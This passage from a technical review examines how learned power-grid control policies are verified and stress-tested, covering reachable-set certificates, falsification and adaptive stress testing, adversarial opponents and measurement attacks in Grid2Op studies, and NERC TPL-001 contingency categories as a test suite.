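The 39-bus certificate relies on a reachable set computed for only 2.5 seconds. Reserves act over seconds to minutes, so the certificate ends before the grid's response is complete. On the Kundur system, the range of possible voltages at one generator was 0.052 pu wide at the end of the calculation, more than half of the permitted band. A longer calculation might therefore fail to show that the voltages stay within the band, even if the real voltages were settling.

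The analysis can also miss what happens between time steps. The four-area model gives the state once per second, and frequency could dip and recover in between. Xie and Alanwar's proofs apply to a discrete-time model too. Extending them to continuous time requires bounding both the error introduced by discretizing time and the states reached within each step.

One way to remove the time limit is to continue the computation until the reachable set lies entirely inside the starting set. If every set along the way was safe, the same argument applies again from there, so the grid stays safe indefinitely as long as the disturbances stay within their bounds and the grid model does not change. The cell graph gives a similar result once following its transitions adds no new cells.

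On the feeder, a short argument covers all later steps. Take k = 5 and d between 0.02 and 0.06. The inverter never raises a voltage that is already high, so e(t) ≤ d. Putting this into the control rule gives e(t+1) ≥ 0.5d + 0.01. Applying the rule once more gives

e(t+2) ≤ d − 0.5(0.5d + 0.01 − 0.02) = 0.75d + 0.005 ≤ 0.05 pu.

For smaller positive d the inverter does nothing, and the case of negative d follows by symmetry. Since e(1) is at most 0.04 pu, the limit holds at every step from the first onwards. The proof works only if the bounds depend on d. With a fixed range for e and another for d, the upper bound would stay at 0.06 pu.

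### Why topology policies are harder

The controllers above adjust a continuous quantity, so a small change in voltage or frequency causes a small change in the action. A topology policy typically scores each available switching action and selects the one with the highest score. A slight change in a line's loading can change which action is selected and reroute power across the grid.

A verifier can bound the difference between the highest action score and each of the others. If the same action scores highest throughout the set, the calculation continues with one grid model. Otherwise the verifier has to split the set by action and follow each part with its own power flow equations. If just two actions remain possible at each five-minute step, there are 4,096 sequences after an hour and about 5 × 10⁸⁶ after a day. Some sequences lead to the same topology, and a policy that acts only when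 a line is heavily loaded would branch less often. Merging sets from different topologies would also limit this growth, but it adds flows that neither grid could produce. For example, if a line carries 60 MW in one topology and 90 MW in the other, a single zonotope around both also includes 75 MW.

Grid2Op's rules make the state even larger because the verifier must track how long each line has been overloaded or disconnected. The simulator's AC power flow solver also prevents bound propagation, as it does for OPF proxies.

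The horizons are also long. Zetto and colleagues' 28-day test had 8,064 steps, whereas the 39-bus certificate covered 125 steps without a neural network. A cell graph would avoid the time limit, but dividing the loading of each of the 14-bus system's 20 lines and transformers into only two ranges gives about a million cells for a single topology.

Many topology policies use graph neural networks, in which each bus or line combines information from its neighbours. For a fixed topology, a simple graph network reduces to ordinary weights and ReLU neurons, so CROWN applies. A switching action changes which elements are neighbours, so the verifier has to rebuild the policy's equations as well as the grid's. Some graph networks also weight the information from each neighbour using softmax, which turns scores into proportions. Xie and Alanwar provide polynomial bounds for softmax but did not apply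 them to grids.

If a policy has memory, the reachable set must also include its internal state. Copying a recurrent network once per time step produces a very large network. Zhang and Xu avoid these copies by recording how the internal state at one step relates to the state at the next. Their calculation starts with an empty memory, although they say it extends to other starting values. For a policy that has run for weeks, the verifier would first need a trustworthy range of values for its memory.

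An engineer can still support a narrower claim by repeating the mixed-integer check of a single decision, under the DC approximation, for every topology from which the policy may act.

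## Automated search for scenarios that break the controller

The proof methods described so far cannot verify a topology policy that makes thousands of decisions in a month, but the policy runs easily in a simulator. An engineer can therefore search for failures with a program that chooses the loads, outages or measurement errors the policy must handle.

### Falsification

Falsification is the search for a sequence of disturbances that makes a system violate a stated property. In the notation of Corso and colleagues, x is the sequence of disturbances, f(x) is the resulting sequence of states, and ψ is the set of all sequences that satisfy the property. Falsification looks for any

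x such that f(x) ∉ ψ.

Random trials would take a long time to find a failure if the policy seldom fails. The search instead minimises a cost that measures how close a run came to a violation. For a voltage limit of 0.05 pu either side of nominal, a natural cost is the smallest margin at any bus i and any step t:

c(x) = min [0.05 − |vᵢ(t) − 1|].

A run with a negative objective value is a counterexample, and the magnitude of the value is the size of the violation. Among safe runs, a lower value means the run came closer to the limit, and the search uses this to choose which scenarios to try next.

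The engineer has to limit what the search may change, for example to loads within 20 percent of forecast or one outage a day. Without such limits the search always finds a failure, because disconnecting every line blacks out any grid.

On the feeder with k = 4, the deviation at the second step is 0.76d + 0.0048 for d between 0.02 and 0.06. It exceeds 0.05 pu only if d is above about 0.0595, so random values of d would find the violation less than 1 percent of the time. A search that starts at d = 0.01 and repeatedly changes d by 0.01 in the direction that raises the deviation finds it in five moves.

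The order of disturbances can matter as much as their size. With correct measurements, the controller with k = 5 just meets the limit. Suppose d = 0.06 and each voltage reading may be wrong by 0.01 pu. If every reading is 0.01 pu too low, the deviation reaches 0.0525 pu at the second step. If the first reading is 0.01 pu too high and the second is 0.01 pu too low, it reaches 0.0575 pu, because the inverter first absorbs too much reactive power and then cuts back too far.

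### Ways to search

Gradient search calculates how the objective changes with each disturbance, then moves all the disturbances in the direction that lowers it. This takes little computation if the engineer has the policy's weights. Without them, the engineer can nudge each input up and down and see how the output changes. *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (Chen, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) did this in under half a second per control step. Outages have no gradient, since a line is either in service or out. *Adversarial optimization leads to over-optimistic security-constrained dispatch, but sampling can help* (Dawson and Fan, 2023) got around this by giving each line a strength that varies smoothly between in service and out. Gradient search can also stop at a local optimum and miss a much worse scenario elsewhere.

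Black-box optimisation only runs scenarios and compares their scores. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) lists several versions. Genetic algorithms recombine the worst scenarios found so far, the cross-entropy method shifts its sampling towards them, and surrogate methods fit a fast approximation of the score to decide what to try next. All three can handle outages. However, they usually treat a whole run as a single point in the search space, which has 2,880 dimensions for a day of five-minute steps with ten adjustable quantities per step.

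Tree search builds the scenario one step at a time, so it can keep the start of a promising run and vary the rest. It extends the branches that have led to the worst outcomes and occasionally tries less explored ones.

A learned opponent is a second policy, trained by reinforcement learning to choose disturbances based on the current state of the grid. Its reward is usually the negative of the controller's. Training it takes many simulations, but afterwards it can attack the controller in new scenarios without another search.

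### The most likely path to failure

A search for the largest violation tends to return absurd combinations of events. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, state the objective as

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … over all sequences that end in failure,

where p(xₜ | sₜ) is the probability of disturbance xₜ when the system is in state sₜ. Reinforcement learning maximises a sum, so the reward at each step is the logarithm of this probability. In the version by Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, a run that ends in failure receives a final reward of 0 and a run that ends safely receives a large penalty, −α. An optional extra term penalises safe runs more the further they were from failing.

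Suppose that in any hour a given line trips with probability 0.001, and load exceeds its forecast by 5 percent with probability 0.1. The table compares three invented three-hour scenarios, with α = 100 and no extra term.

| Scenario | Probability | Worst overload | Sum of logarithms | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three given lines trip, one each hour | 10⁻⁹ | 60% | −20.7 | −20.7 |
| One line trips, then load is high for two hours | 10⁻⁵ | 4% | −11.5 | −11.5 |
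| Load is high for three hours | 10⁻³ | None | −6.9 | −106.9 |

A search for the largest violation would select the first scenario, the triple outage. Adaptive stress testing selects the second, which also breaks the limit and is 10,000 times as likely. The penalty on safe runs has to be large enough. With α = 10, the third scenario, which is safe, would score −16.9 and beat the first, so the search would return a safe run if the triple outage were the only failure.

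The ranking can be wrong if the probabilities are wrong. The example treats line trips as independent, but one storm can bring down several lines. If each further trip had a probability of 0.1 once the first line was down, the triple outage would be as likely as the second scenario. Koren and colleagues point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of every other failure. This bound applies to each path separately, so many less likely paths can still add up to a high risk. It also fails if the search has stopped at a local optimum.

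Lee and colleagues tested the method on ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid a collision. They had only a compiled program whose internal state they could not see, so their tree search controlled the simulator by choosing the seeds for its random number generator. In 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, it found a path to a near mid-air collision. In three-aircraft encounters it found 25, including a known design flaw in which all three aircraft receive conflicting messages and none gets out of the way.

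They also ran ACAS X and its predecessor side by side and rewarded the search for finding failures that occurred only in ACAS X. The search found such failures in 10 of 2,700 encounters. A grid operator could use the same comparison to find conditions in which a learned policy fails but the existing controls do not.

### Opponents that disconnect lines

An opponent in Grid2Op, unlike a fixed list of outages, can choose when to disconnect a line. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) describes the opponent that RTE used in its second 2020 competition. Once a day, at a random time, it disconnected one of ten lines for four hours, favouring lines that were more heavily loaded than usual. Entrants could train against it. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) describes a 6 a.m. attack on a high-voltage line.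 Only one agent survived the attack, by taking 20 switching and dispatch actions over the next four hours, and that agent failed later in the same scenario.

Omnes and colleagues then asked whether such agents had learned to keep the grid N-1 secure. They ran several agents without an opponent through 24 scenarios, each a week long. At every step they simulated the loss of each of the ten lines and gave it a score of 1 if no overload followed, or 0 otherwise. They sorted the scores from lowest to highest and added them with weights

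wⱼ = exp[−λ(j − 1)/(n − 1)],

where n is the number of lines. They chose λ so that the worst fifth of the lines carries 95 percent of the weight. With ten lines, the worst one alone carries about 78 percent, so a single dangerous outage cuts the total to 22 percent of its maximum.

One agent from the opponent competition, rl_agnet, had the highest average score on almost every scenario. For each of the ten lines, an outage was less likely to cause an overload under this agent than under a simple baseline that reconnects lines. Two other agents that had scored well in the competition did no better than the baseline overall. Omnes and colleagues suspect that these two rely on repairing the damage after an attack. Their measure doesn't count such repairs, because it checks for overloads before the agent can respond. European rules allow for remedial actions, so a low score on this measure does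 not prove that the grid was in the alert state.

The study is weak evidence that adversarial training (training against an opponent) caused the improvement, because it included only one strong agent from a competition without an opponent, and different teams designed the agents.

Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, trained an opponent to attack the KAIST and PARL agents, which won the two 2020 competitions. Every 50 steps (about four hours), the opponent could disconnect one line from a set containing roughly a sixth of the grid's lines. They excluded lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout, since no policy could have responded in time. The table gives the average number of steps before a blackout, out of a maximum of 864 (three days).

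| Agent and grid | No opponent | Random line | Random, favouring loaded lines | Learned opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST, 14-bus | 813 | 343 | 322 | 160 |
| KAIST, 36 substations | 738 | 55 | 44 | 35 |
| PARL, 36 substations | 864 | 104 | 155 | 7 |

On the larger grid, random outages caused most of the drop in the KAIST agent's survival, and the learned opponent shortened it only a little further. The PARL agent, which had won the competition with the random opponent, lasted only 7 steps against the learned one. Attacks also came about six times as often as in that competition, which explains part of the losses in every column. Random outages are still hard for newer agents. When van der Sar and colleagues tested twelve configurations of a 14-bus agent with an opponent, none completed a run, and all survived less than 5 percent of the steps.

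An opponent trained against one policy was also effective against others. The one trained on the KAIST agent cut the survival of the third-placed agent in the same competition from 451 steps to 98. Keeping a policy's weights secret therefore offers little protection. The KAIST agent lasted far longer than the third-placed agent without an opponent, but it lasted only 18 steps against this one, fewer than the third-placed agent did.

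Pan and colleagues next retrained the KAIST agent on the larger grid against one opponent at a time. Each row below is a training opponent, and the columns show how many steps the agent survived.

| Opponent in training | Tested without opponent | Random line | Random, favouring loaded lines | Learned opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random line | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
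| Random, favouring loaded lines | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Training against the learned opponent helped in every test and eliminated blackouts in the ten scenarios without attacks. Under attack, the grid controlled by the retrained agent still blacked out after an average of 28 hours. Training against random outages did not help against the learned opponent.

### Errors in what the policy measures

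A search can also change only the measurements the policy receives, without changing the grid itself. These changes resemble the adversarial examples that mixed-integer optimisation finds for security classifiers.

Chen and colleagues tested voltage controllers by adding errors of up to 5 percent to their input measurements. On the 39-bus system, one learned policy and a conventional predictive controller both had an average reward of about −1.4 with correct measurements. Random errors lowered the learned policy's reward to −2.2, and errors chosen by gradient search lowered it to −8.2. The conventional controller, which used a DC model of the grid, had a reward of −2.4 under the errors chosen by search. Testing with random errors alone would have made the learned policy look almost as dependable as the conventional controller.

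*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) tests a policy that sets inverters, capacitors, transformer taps and batteries on the 123-bus distribution system once an hour. It compares two gradient attacks on the policy's voltage readings, both limited to an error of 0.1. The fast gradient sign method changes all the readings in one step, while projected gradient descent takes 20 smaller steps and corrects its direction after each. Over 50 simulated days, voltage violations rose from 650 without an attack to 3,000 with the one-step attack and 5,437 with the 20-step attack. The one-step attack lowered the reward more despite causing fewer violations, so an engineer who judged the attacks by reward would have picked the wrong one as more dangerous.

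The policy trained against the 20-step attack had no violations under that attack or the weaker one-step attack. A policy trained against the one-step attack had no violations under that attack but 257 under the 20-step attack. Chung and Zhang also cite work that looks for the smallest changes to inverter settings that destabilise a microgrid.

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) compares three sources of error on one agent that controls the topology of a 14-bus grid. Random errors imitated missing or faulty measurements, a gradient search tried at each step to make the agent's preferred action less attractive, and a learned opponent chose when and how to interfere. The gradient search changed fewer than two actions per 1,000 steps, and survival and total reward stayed above 90 percent of normal. The learned opponent changed 53 actions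 per 1,000 steps and reduced survival, total reward and reward per action to below 30 percent of normal.

The comparison slightly favors the learned opponent, because the gradient search could change each value by at most 10 percent, while the learned opponent could also replace up to three values with zero or a very large number. Part of its advantage may therefore come from larger errors rather than better timing.

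*ROAM* (2026) tests policies that defend a grid by changing its configuration so that attackers' information goes out of date. On the 14-bus system, one policy did 2.6 times worse on a central performance measure against a fully trained learned attacker than in the standard evaluation, and another did 1.9 times worse on the 57-bus system.

### Physical plausibility

Line outages in a simulator respect the power flow equations because the solver recalculates the grid after each one, but altered measurements may not. Suppose 100 MW flows into a bus, 60 MW flows out on another line, and the local load takes 40 MW. Raising only the load reading by 10 percent, to 44 MW, makes the measurements inconsistent by 4 MW. Control centres use state estimation, which fits one consistent set of voltages and flows to all the measurements and flags readings that disagree with it. An attacker would also have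 to alter other readings to hide the change.

Most of these tests limit only the size of each error. Tjhay and colleagues took their 10 percent limit from an earlier study, which found that state estimation could not detect errors below it. Whether this finding holds on another grid depends on how many redundant meters that grid has, and it does not cover readings replaced with zero. Chung and Zhang's limit is also generous if it is in per unit, since an error of 0.1 pu can make the lowest permitted voltage, 0.95 pu, look like the highest, 1.05 pu.

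A stricter test would run each altered set of measurements through the operator's state estimator, discard the sets it flags, and give the policy the estimator's output for the rest, as would happen in a control room. An attack that passes this check is much stronger evidence of a weakness than one that only keeps its changes below a set percentage. Failures caused by implausible measurements can still be useful, since meters do fail and report zero, but they may show that the data checks need fixing instead of the policy.

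Physical disturbances also need to be checked for realism. Dawson and Fan treat the strength of a line as a continuous value, so a line can be partially lost, and the worst case they found on the 14-bus system included a partial loss. This could represent the loss of one of two parallel circuits, but a single circuit can't be partially disconnected.

### Overfitting to the opponent

A retrained policy may learn to handle the attacks its opponent uses most but remain weak against others. Dawson and Fan demonstrated this problem with a dispatch optimiser, which sets generator outputs and voltages without a learned policy. The optimiser and an adversary took turns, one improving the dispatch and the other making ten outage scenarios worse. The final dispatch on the 14-bus system was safe in all ten. They then drew a million random outages, and 17.7 percent led to worse violations than any of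 the ten.

They fixed this by sampling outages in proportion to both severity and probability, which kept the set varied and stopped the search from converging on nearby local optima. None of the million random outages was then worse than the sampled ones, though the new dispatch cost more to run. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) proposes a similar method for learned policies, in which each training run uses an opponent drawn at random from a group. If the policy adapts too closely to one opponent, another can exploit the weakness.

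Pan and colleagues kept their learned opponent fixed while they retrained the KAIST agent and then tested the agent against it, so the rise from 46 to 333 steps shows resistance to that opponent. The improvement against random outages suggests the agent learned something more general, but a new opponent trained against the retrained agent could still find other weaknesses. Chung and Zhang's zero-violation result has the same limitation, because they tested with the attacks used in training or weaker ones.

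*Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) reports that topology agents trained with an opponent earned lower rewards but varied less between training runs, and interprets this as greater robustness. Lower variation shows that training is repeatable, but it is little evidence of how an agent would handle an attack it has not encountered.

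### When the search finds nothing

Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters for collisions and found none in 82 of them. They conclude that in those encounters either no collision was possible from the starting point or the search missed one. A search that finds no failures in a grid policy may likewise have missed them.

When a search finds no failure, the strength of that evidence depends on whether the method could have found one. If Tjhay and colleagues had used only gradient search, they would have reported that the agent kept more than 90 percent of its performance. An engineer can check a search by first running it on a policy with a known fault, such as the feeder controller with k = 4. Reporting the smallest margin found also helps. If many searches from different starting points all end with voltages 0.03 pu inside the limit, a nearby violation is less likely than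 if they end 0.001 pu inside it.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification tends to converge on a single failure and leave others unexplored. The engineer therefore has to search again after fixing a fault, and should keep the old counterexample as a permanent test in case a later version of the policy brings the fault back.

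## Contingency lists as a test suite

The results of an automated search depend on which disturbances it may use, so teams that set different limits can't easily compare their findings. Network planners work from a common list, which in North America is NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements* (TPL-001-5.1), in effect since July 2023. It defines eight categories of planning event, P0 to P7, and what the network must achieve in each. Engineers can test a learned policy on the same events, but they have to adapt the list first, because planners use it to decide whether a network needs reinforcing.

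### The planning events

Most of the events begin with a fault, or short circuit. A three-phase fault involves all three conductors of a line. A single line-to-ground fault connects one conductor to earth and is usually less severe. In the table, "one element" means a generator, a transmission circuit, a transformer, a shunt device (such as a capacitor bank that supports voltage) or one pole of a direct-current line. Firm service is power delivery that is contracted to be uninterrupted.

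| Category | Initial condition | Event | Fault type | Interrupt firm service or shed load? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | Normal | None | None | No |
| P1 | Normal | Loss of one element | Three-phase | No |
| P2 | Normal | A line section opens at one end | None | No |
| P2 | Normal | Fault on a busbar section or inside a breaker | Line-to-ground | Only at 300 kV or below; at any voltage for a breaker that ties two busbars |
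| P3 | One generator lost, then system adjustments | Loss of one more element | Three-phase | No |
| P4 | Normal | Fault, and a breaker sticks closed | Line-to-ground | As for P2 faults |
| P5 | Normal | Fault, and a protection component without a backup fails | Line-to-ground | Only at 300 kV or below |
| P6 | One element other than a generator lost, then system adjustments | Loss of another such element | Three-phase | Yes |
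| P7 | Normal | Loss of two adjacent circuits on the same towers, or of both poles of a direct-current line | Line-to-ground | Yes |

For the loss of a single direct-current pole, planners simulate a line-to-ground fault in every category.

After any event except P0, customers may lose power if the disconnected equipment was supplying them. The last column covers other customers, whom the operator would disconnect to relieve the grid. The standard allows some exceptions to "No". Planners may curtail firm service by redispatching generators that are obliged to take part, provided nobody loses power. For P1, P3 and the opening of a line section, US planners may also plan to shed up to 75 MW of load in limited circumstances, after an open consultation. Outside these exceptions, a policy that sheds load after a P1 event fails the test, even if it restores frequency perfectly.

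In every category, the grid must remain stable, without cascading failures or uncontrolled splitting into islands, and must settle with equipment within its ratings and voltages within their limits. After a P1 event, no generator may lose synchronism unless fault clearing disconnects it. After a P2 to P7 event, a generator may lose synchronism, but the resulting swings must not trip other transmission equipment. Planners also set their own limits for oscillation damping and for how far and how long voltage may dip.

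The extreme events are more severe and include losing a second element before anyone can adjust the system, losing a whole substation or every line along one route, and wide-area events such as wildfires, hurricanes and a successful cyber attack. These events have no pass mark, but if a simulation shows cascading, planners must evaluate ways to make it less likely or less harmful. A separate planning standard covers extreme heat and cold.

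NERC is revising the standard to better represent solar plants, wind farms and batteries. *August 2026 NERC Update* (Henry, 2026) reports that the new version, TPL-001-6, passed its final ballot on July 23, 2026. Texas RE (2026), the reliability body for most of Texas, reports that the ballot drew 87.5 percent approval and that NERC's board is due to decide in October. NERC's *Project 2025-04 Order No. 901 Planning Studies* gives November 4, 2026 as the deadline for filing the standard with FERC.

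### Turning an event into a test episode

An engineer can build every test episode in the same way:

1. Choose the load, generation and any equipment out for maintenance, and run the closed loop until the grid settles.
2. Apply the fault, then disconnect the elements that protection would disconnect, after the delay it would need.
3. Continue with the policy, relays and other automatic controls all active until the grid settles or collapses.
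4. For P3 and P6, apply the second loss after a chosen interval and repeat step 3.
5. Check every limit throughout and record the smallest margin.
6. Repeat the episode with the existing controls in place of the policy.

The last step separates faults in the policy from weaknesses in the network. If the grid fails in both runs, the network may need to be reinforced regardless of what controls it.

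The limits in step 5 define the set of acceptable states S(t). For example, if a planner allows voltage to stay below 0.80 pu for at most half a second, S(t) excludes voltages below 0.80 pu after that half second.

Thermal limits can also depend on time. The standard allows switching and redispatch after an event if operators can complete them within the rating's time limit. If a line can carry 400 MW indefinitely and 480 MW for 30 minutes, an outage that leaves it at 450 MW is not yet a failure. A topology policy that changes one substation every five minutes has six decisions to bring the flow below 400 MW.

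The pass criteria below are additional to the general limits on stability, ratings and voltage.

| Category | Episode | Additional pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | Several days without a fault | No load shedding |
| P1 | One element trips | No generator loses synchronism; no load shedding |
| P2 | Several elements trip at one substation | Load shedding only where the standard permits it |
| P3 | A generator trips, the policy adjusts the grid, another element trips | No load shedding after either loss |
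| P4 | A breaker sticks, so the voltage dip lasts longer and more elements trip | The policy's response to the dip trips nothing further |
| P5 | Protection fails at one substation, and the policy can't switch equipment there | Recovery without the blocked actions |
| P6 | A line trips, the policy adjusts the grid, another line trips | No more load shedding than with existing controls |
| P7 | Two circuits on the same towers trip together | No more load shedding than with existing controls |
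| Extreme | The second loss comes before the policy can act, or a whole substation trips | An outcome no worse than with existing controls |

A controller can wrongly pass an episode if the simulated customers behave too simply. Henry reports that on July 22, 2026, data centres in the Dominion system cut their demand by about 3.8 GW after a fault that protection had cleared as expected. The standard lists the loss of a large load as an extreme event, but here it followed an ordinary fault. A simulation with constant loads would miss this drop in demand, and a voltage policy trained to raise voltage after faults might then raise it when it should be lowered.

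### Two losses with time to adjust

P3 and P6 are the most informative categories for a policy that replaces an operator's decisions, because the policy responds to the first loss and the grid must then survive a second in whatever condition the policy has left it.

Suppose three identical lines, each rated at 100 MW, carry 180 MW into a region, or 60 MW each. If one trips, the other two carry 90 MW each. Now a 45 MW generator in the region trips and imports rise to 225 MW, or 75 MW per line. No line exceeds its rating, but if one trips next, the other two will be overloaded at 112.5 MW each.

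The policy can prepare by starting 25 MW of generation inside the region, which lowers imports to 200 MW. If it waits until the line trips, it must redispatch within the time allowed by the lines' short-term ratings. It may not shed load, because this is a P3 event. A policy trained only to prevent existing overloads has no reason to act at 75 percent loading. Training under Grid2Op's basic rules, which van der Sar and colleagues compare to N-0, produces this kind of policy, so a high survival score is weak evidence of how it would do in P3.

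A pair of line outages is a P6 event if there is time for adjustments between the losses, and an extreme event if not. The standard doesn't fix the interval, so a test suite should use several. One should be shorter than the policy's decision step. Another should be just long enough for the policy to complete half of a sequence of switching actions, since an intermediate topology may be weaker than both the original and the final one.

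### When protection fails

P5 covers a failure in the equipment that detects faults and orders breakers to open. In P4, that equipment works but a breaker sticks. Le and Kidney are compliance engineers at the Northeast Power Coordinating Council, which audits utilities. Their *TPL-001-5.1 P5 Contingencies and Auditor Expectations* traces the current P5 rules to three major disturbances between 2004 and 2008, in each of which a single failed component had disabled protection.

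The standard names four components to consider if they have no adequate backup: a relay, a communications system, a substation's direct-current supply and the control circuits up to the breakers' trip coils. Planners may leave out a communications system or direct-current supply that reports its own failures to a control centre, because staff would learn of the fault and could repair it.

Le and Kidney point out that losing the direct-current supply can disable all the protection at a substation, including its local backup. Relays at other substations then have to clear the fault, which takes longer and disconnects more lines. The breakers at the affected substation need the same supply to open, so they would not respond to a learned policy's switching commands either. A simulator that models P5 only as a longer fault would let the policy stabilize the grid with actions that are impossible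 in practice. The test episode must block those actions and should also check how the policy behaves when it isn't notified that its command has failed.

Auditors expect utilities to show how they identify components without backup and to document the fault-clearing times they assume. They also check a sample of the actual protection systems. Anyone testing a policy can use these records as a ready-made list of P5 cases. Utilities have had to plan corrections for P5 failures of this kind since July 2025.

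### How many cases there are

A grid with N elements has N(N − 1)/2 pairs and N(N − 1)(N − 2)/6 triples. The table gives these counts for 1,000 elements, and the totals when each hour of a year is treated as a separate starting condition.

| Elements lost | Combinations | Combinations over 8,760 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 8.76 million |
| 2 | 499,500 | 4.4 billion |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | 1.5 trillion |

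Manoharan (2026), in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, measured about 12 milliseconds for the AC power flow after one outage on a 300-bus system. At that speed, solving all 4.4 billion pairs would take about 20 months on one processor. Simulating an hour of the policy's decisions after each pair, at five-minute steps, would raise the total to about 20 years. For P6, the order of the two losses also matters because the policy responds to the first before the second occurs, so the number of cases doubles.

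A thousand processors could finish those 40 years of computing in about two weeks, so testing every pair takes a lot of computing but is possible when a steady-state power flow is enough. Dynamic simulation is much slower. Althoff needed 1.5 seconds for each run on a 30-bus system. At that speed, running one simulation for every pair in every hour would take more than 200 years on a single processor, and each run would take longer on a grid with 1,000 elements.

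Planners simulate only some of the possible cases. The standard requires annual studies of selected peak and off-peak conditions, with variations in load, power transfers and other assumptions, but not of every hour. Within each category, engineers simulate the events they expect to have the most severe effects and document their reasons. This is reasonable for equipment whose behaviour they know well, but a learned policy may fail at an ordinary load level after an outage that no engineer would have considered severe.

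### The danger of screening out the wrong cases

Contingency screening ranks outages with a fast approximation so that engineers can reserve full calculations for the worst. The usual method estimates the flow on line i after line j trips as

Fᵢ + LᵢⱼFⱼ,

where Fᵢ and Fⱼ are the flows before the outage and Lᵢⱼ is the fraction of line j's flow that moves to line i. If line i carries 60 MW, line j carries 80 MW and the fraction is 0.4, the estimate is 92 MW. With a rating of 100 MW, the screen discards the case as safe.

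Suppose the policy splits a substation to relieve an overload elsewhere. Even if the two flows stay the same, the fraction may rise to 0.7, and the same outage would then put 116 MW on line i. An engineer who drew up the list before the policy was running would have discarded this dangerous case. Screening the grid again after each action catches it, but misses any outage that becomes dangerous only because of what the policy does afterwards, because the formula assumes that no control acts after the outage.

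The approximation can also fail when a policy moves the grid into unfamiliar conditions. Manoharan, at the US Electric Power Research Institute, tested several screens on a 1,354-bus model under increased loads. The table shows how many of the outages each screen skipped would have overloaded a line.

| Screen | Skipped outages that cause an overload | Full calculations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear estimate | 33.5% | 1% |
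| Linear estimate with a 10% margin | 33.6% | 1% |
| Threshold set from past data | 67.1% | 0% |
| Highest-ranked outages only | 6.8% | 47% |
| Audited screening | 1.1% | 47% |

About 34 percent of all outages in this test caused an overload, so the linear estimate did no better than skipping outages at random.

Manoharan's remedy, audited screening, adds a random check. An engineer ranks all outages with the linear estimate, then runs full calculations on a random sample regardless of rank. The method starts with the outages ranked safest and raises the cut-off as long as the sample shows, at a chosen confidence, that at most a fraction α of the outages below it cause overloads. The engineer then runs full calculations on every outage above the cut-off. A poor estimate slows the method but does not invalidate the bound, because the bound depends only on the sample.

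If a fraction α of the outages were dangerous, a random sample of n would miss all of them with probability of about (1 − α)ⁿ. With no overloads in the sample, 90 percent confidence therefore requires

n ≥ ln 0.1 / ln(1 − α).

This gives a minimum of 15 outages for α = 0.15, the value used in the tests above, and 45 for α = 0.05. Because the method also set the sample size based on the results, the minimum for α = 0.15 rose to 27. The tests sampled far more, at least 20 percent of the outages at each operating point, or about 350 on the 1,354-bus system.

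The evidence about controllers is weaker than the evidence about heavier loads. When Manoharan replaced a simple dispatch rule on the 300-bus system with an optimiser that minimises cost and ignores N-1 limits, the share of outages causing overloads rose from 30 to 61 percent. A threshold set under the old rule let through 16.6 percent dangerous cases, just above the permitted 15. Audited screening let through 4.3 percent but needed 84 percent of the full calculations, so it saved little computation. Manoharan leaves testing a trained policy to future work.

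Even a valid bound does not satisfy a rule that every listed event must pass. If a random sample of 2,302 of the 499,500 pairs discussed earlier contains no failures, we can be 90 percent confident that at most 0.1 percent of the pairs are dangerous, but that still allows about 500 dangerous pairs. Manoharan therefore presents the method as a supplement where rules require operators to check every contingency. The method's guarantee also covers only line overloads, not voltage.

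Sampling can reveal more about a learned policy if the engineer runs a full closed-loop episode for each sampled outage instead of a single power flow. These episodes can catch outages that become dangerous because of how the policy responds. The statistics remain valid because they require only a pass or fail for each case.

### A learned agent and up to five lost lines

Peter and Korkali (2024), in *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested a topology agent with N-k screening in Grid2Op. They believed this was the first such test of a learned agent. They used a 14-bus grid with 20 lines and raised its load by 25 percent. There are 21,699 combinations of one to five lost lines, few enough to simulate them all.

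The agent follows a general policy while every line is below a loading threshold and a critical policy when any line exceeds it. A graph neural network processes the measurements for both policies. The reward favours doing nothing, penalises overloaded lines and increases with survival time. An opponent disconnects heavily loaded lines at every step.

The table shows the average scores, apparently in time steps survived out of about 100, or roughly eight hours at five minutes per step.

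| Lines lost at the start | With the agent | Without an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.10 | 70.20 |
| 2 | 98.97 | 37.45 |
| 3 | 99.05 | 15.28 |
| 4 | 99.13 | 4.56 |
| 5 | 99.11 | 0.93 |

The agent clearly kept the grid running longer than no control did, but oddly, it did better after the grid lost five lines than after it lost one. In the standard 14-bus network, only one branch connects bus 8 and its generator to the rest of the grid, and a Grid2Op run normally ends when a generator is disconnected. That branch is in 5 percent of the single outages and 25 percent of the five-line outages. If losing it ends the run at once, no agent can average much more than 95 steps after single outages or 75 after five-line outages. The single-outage score fits its ceiling, but the other scores are far above theirs. Peter and Korkali used a slightly modified network, which may explain the difference,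 or the agent may have been able to reconnect lines before the simulator ended the run.

Their rule for the opponent is also unclear. As written, it disconnects every line whenever none is heavily loaded, which would black out the grid immediately, so the simulation must have worked differently. These uncertainties make the size of the agent's advantage hard to interpret. A planner would want the result for each outage anyway. An average of 95.1 over 20 single outages could mean that the grid survived 19 and collapsed almost at once in the other, which would fail N-1.

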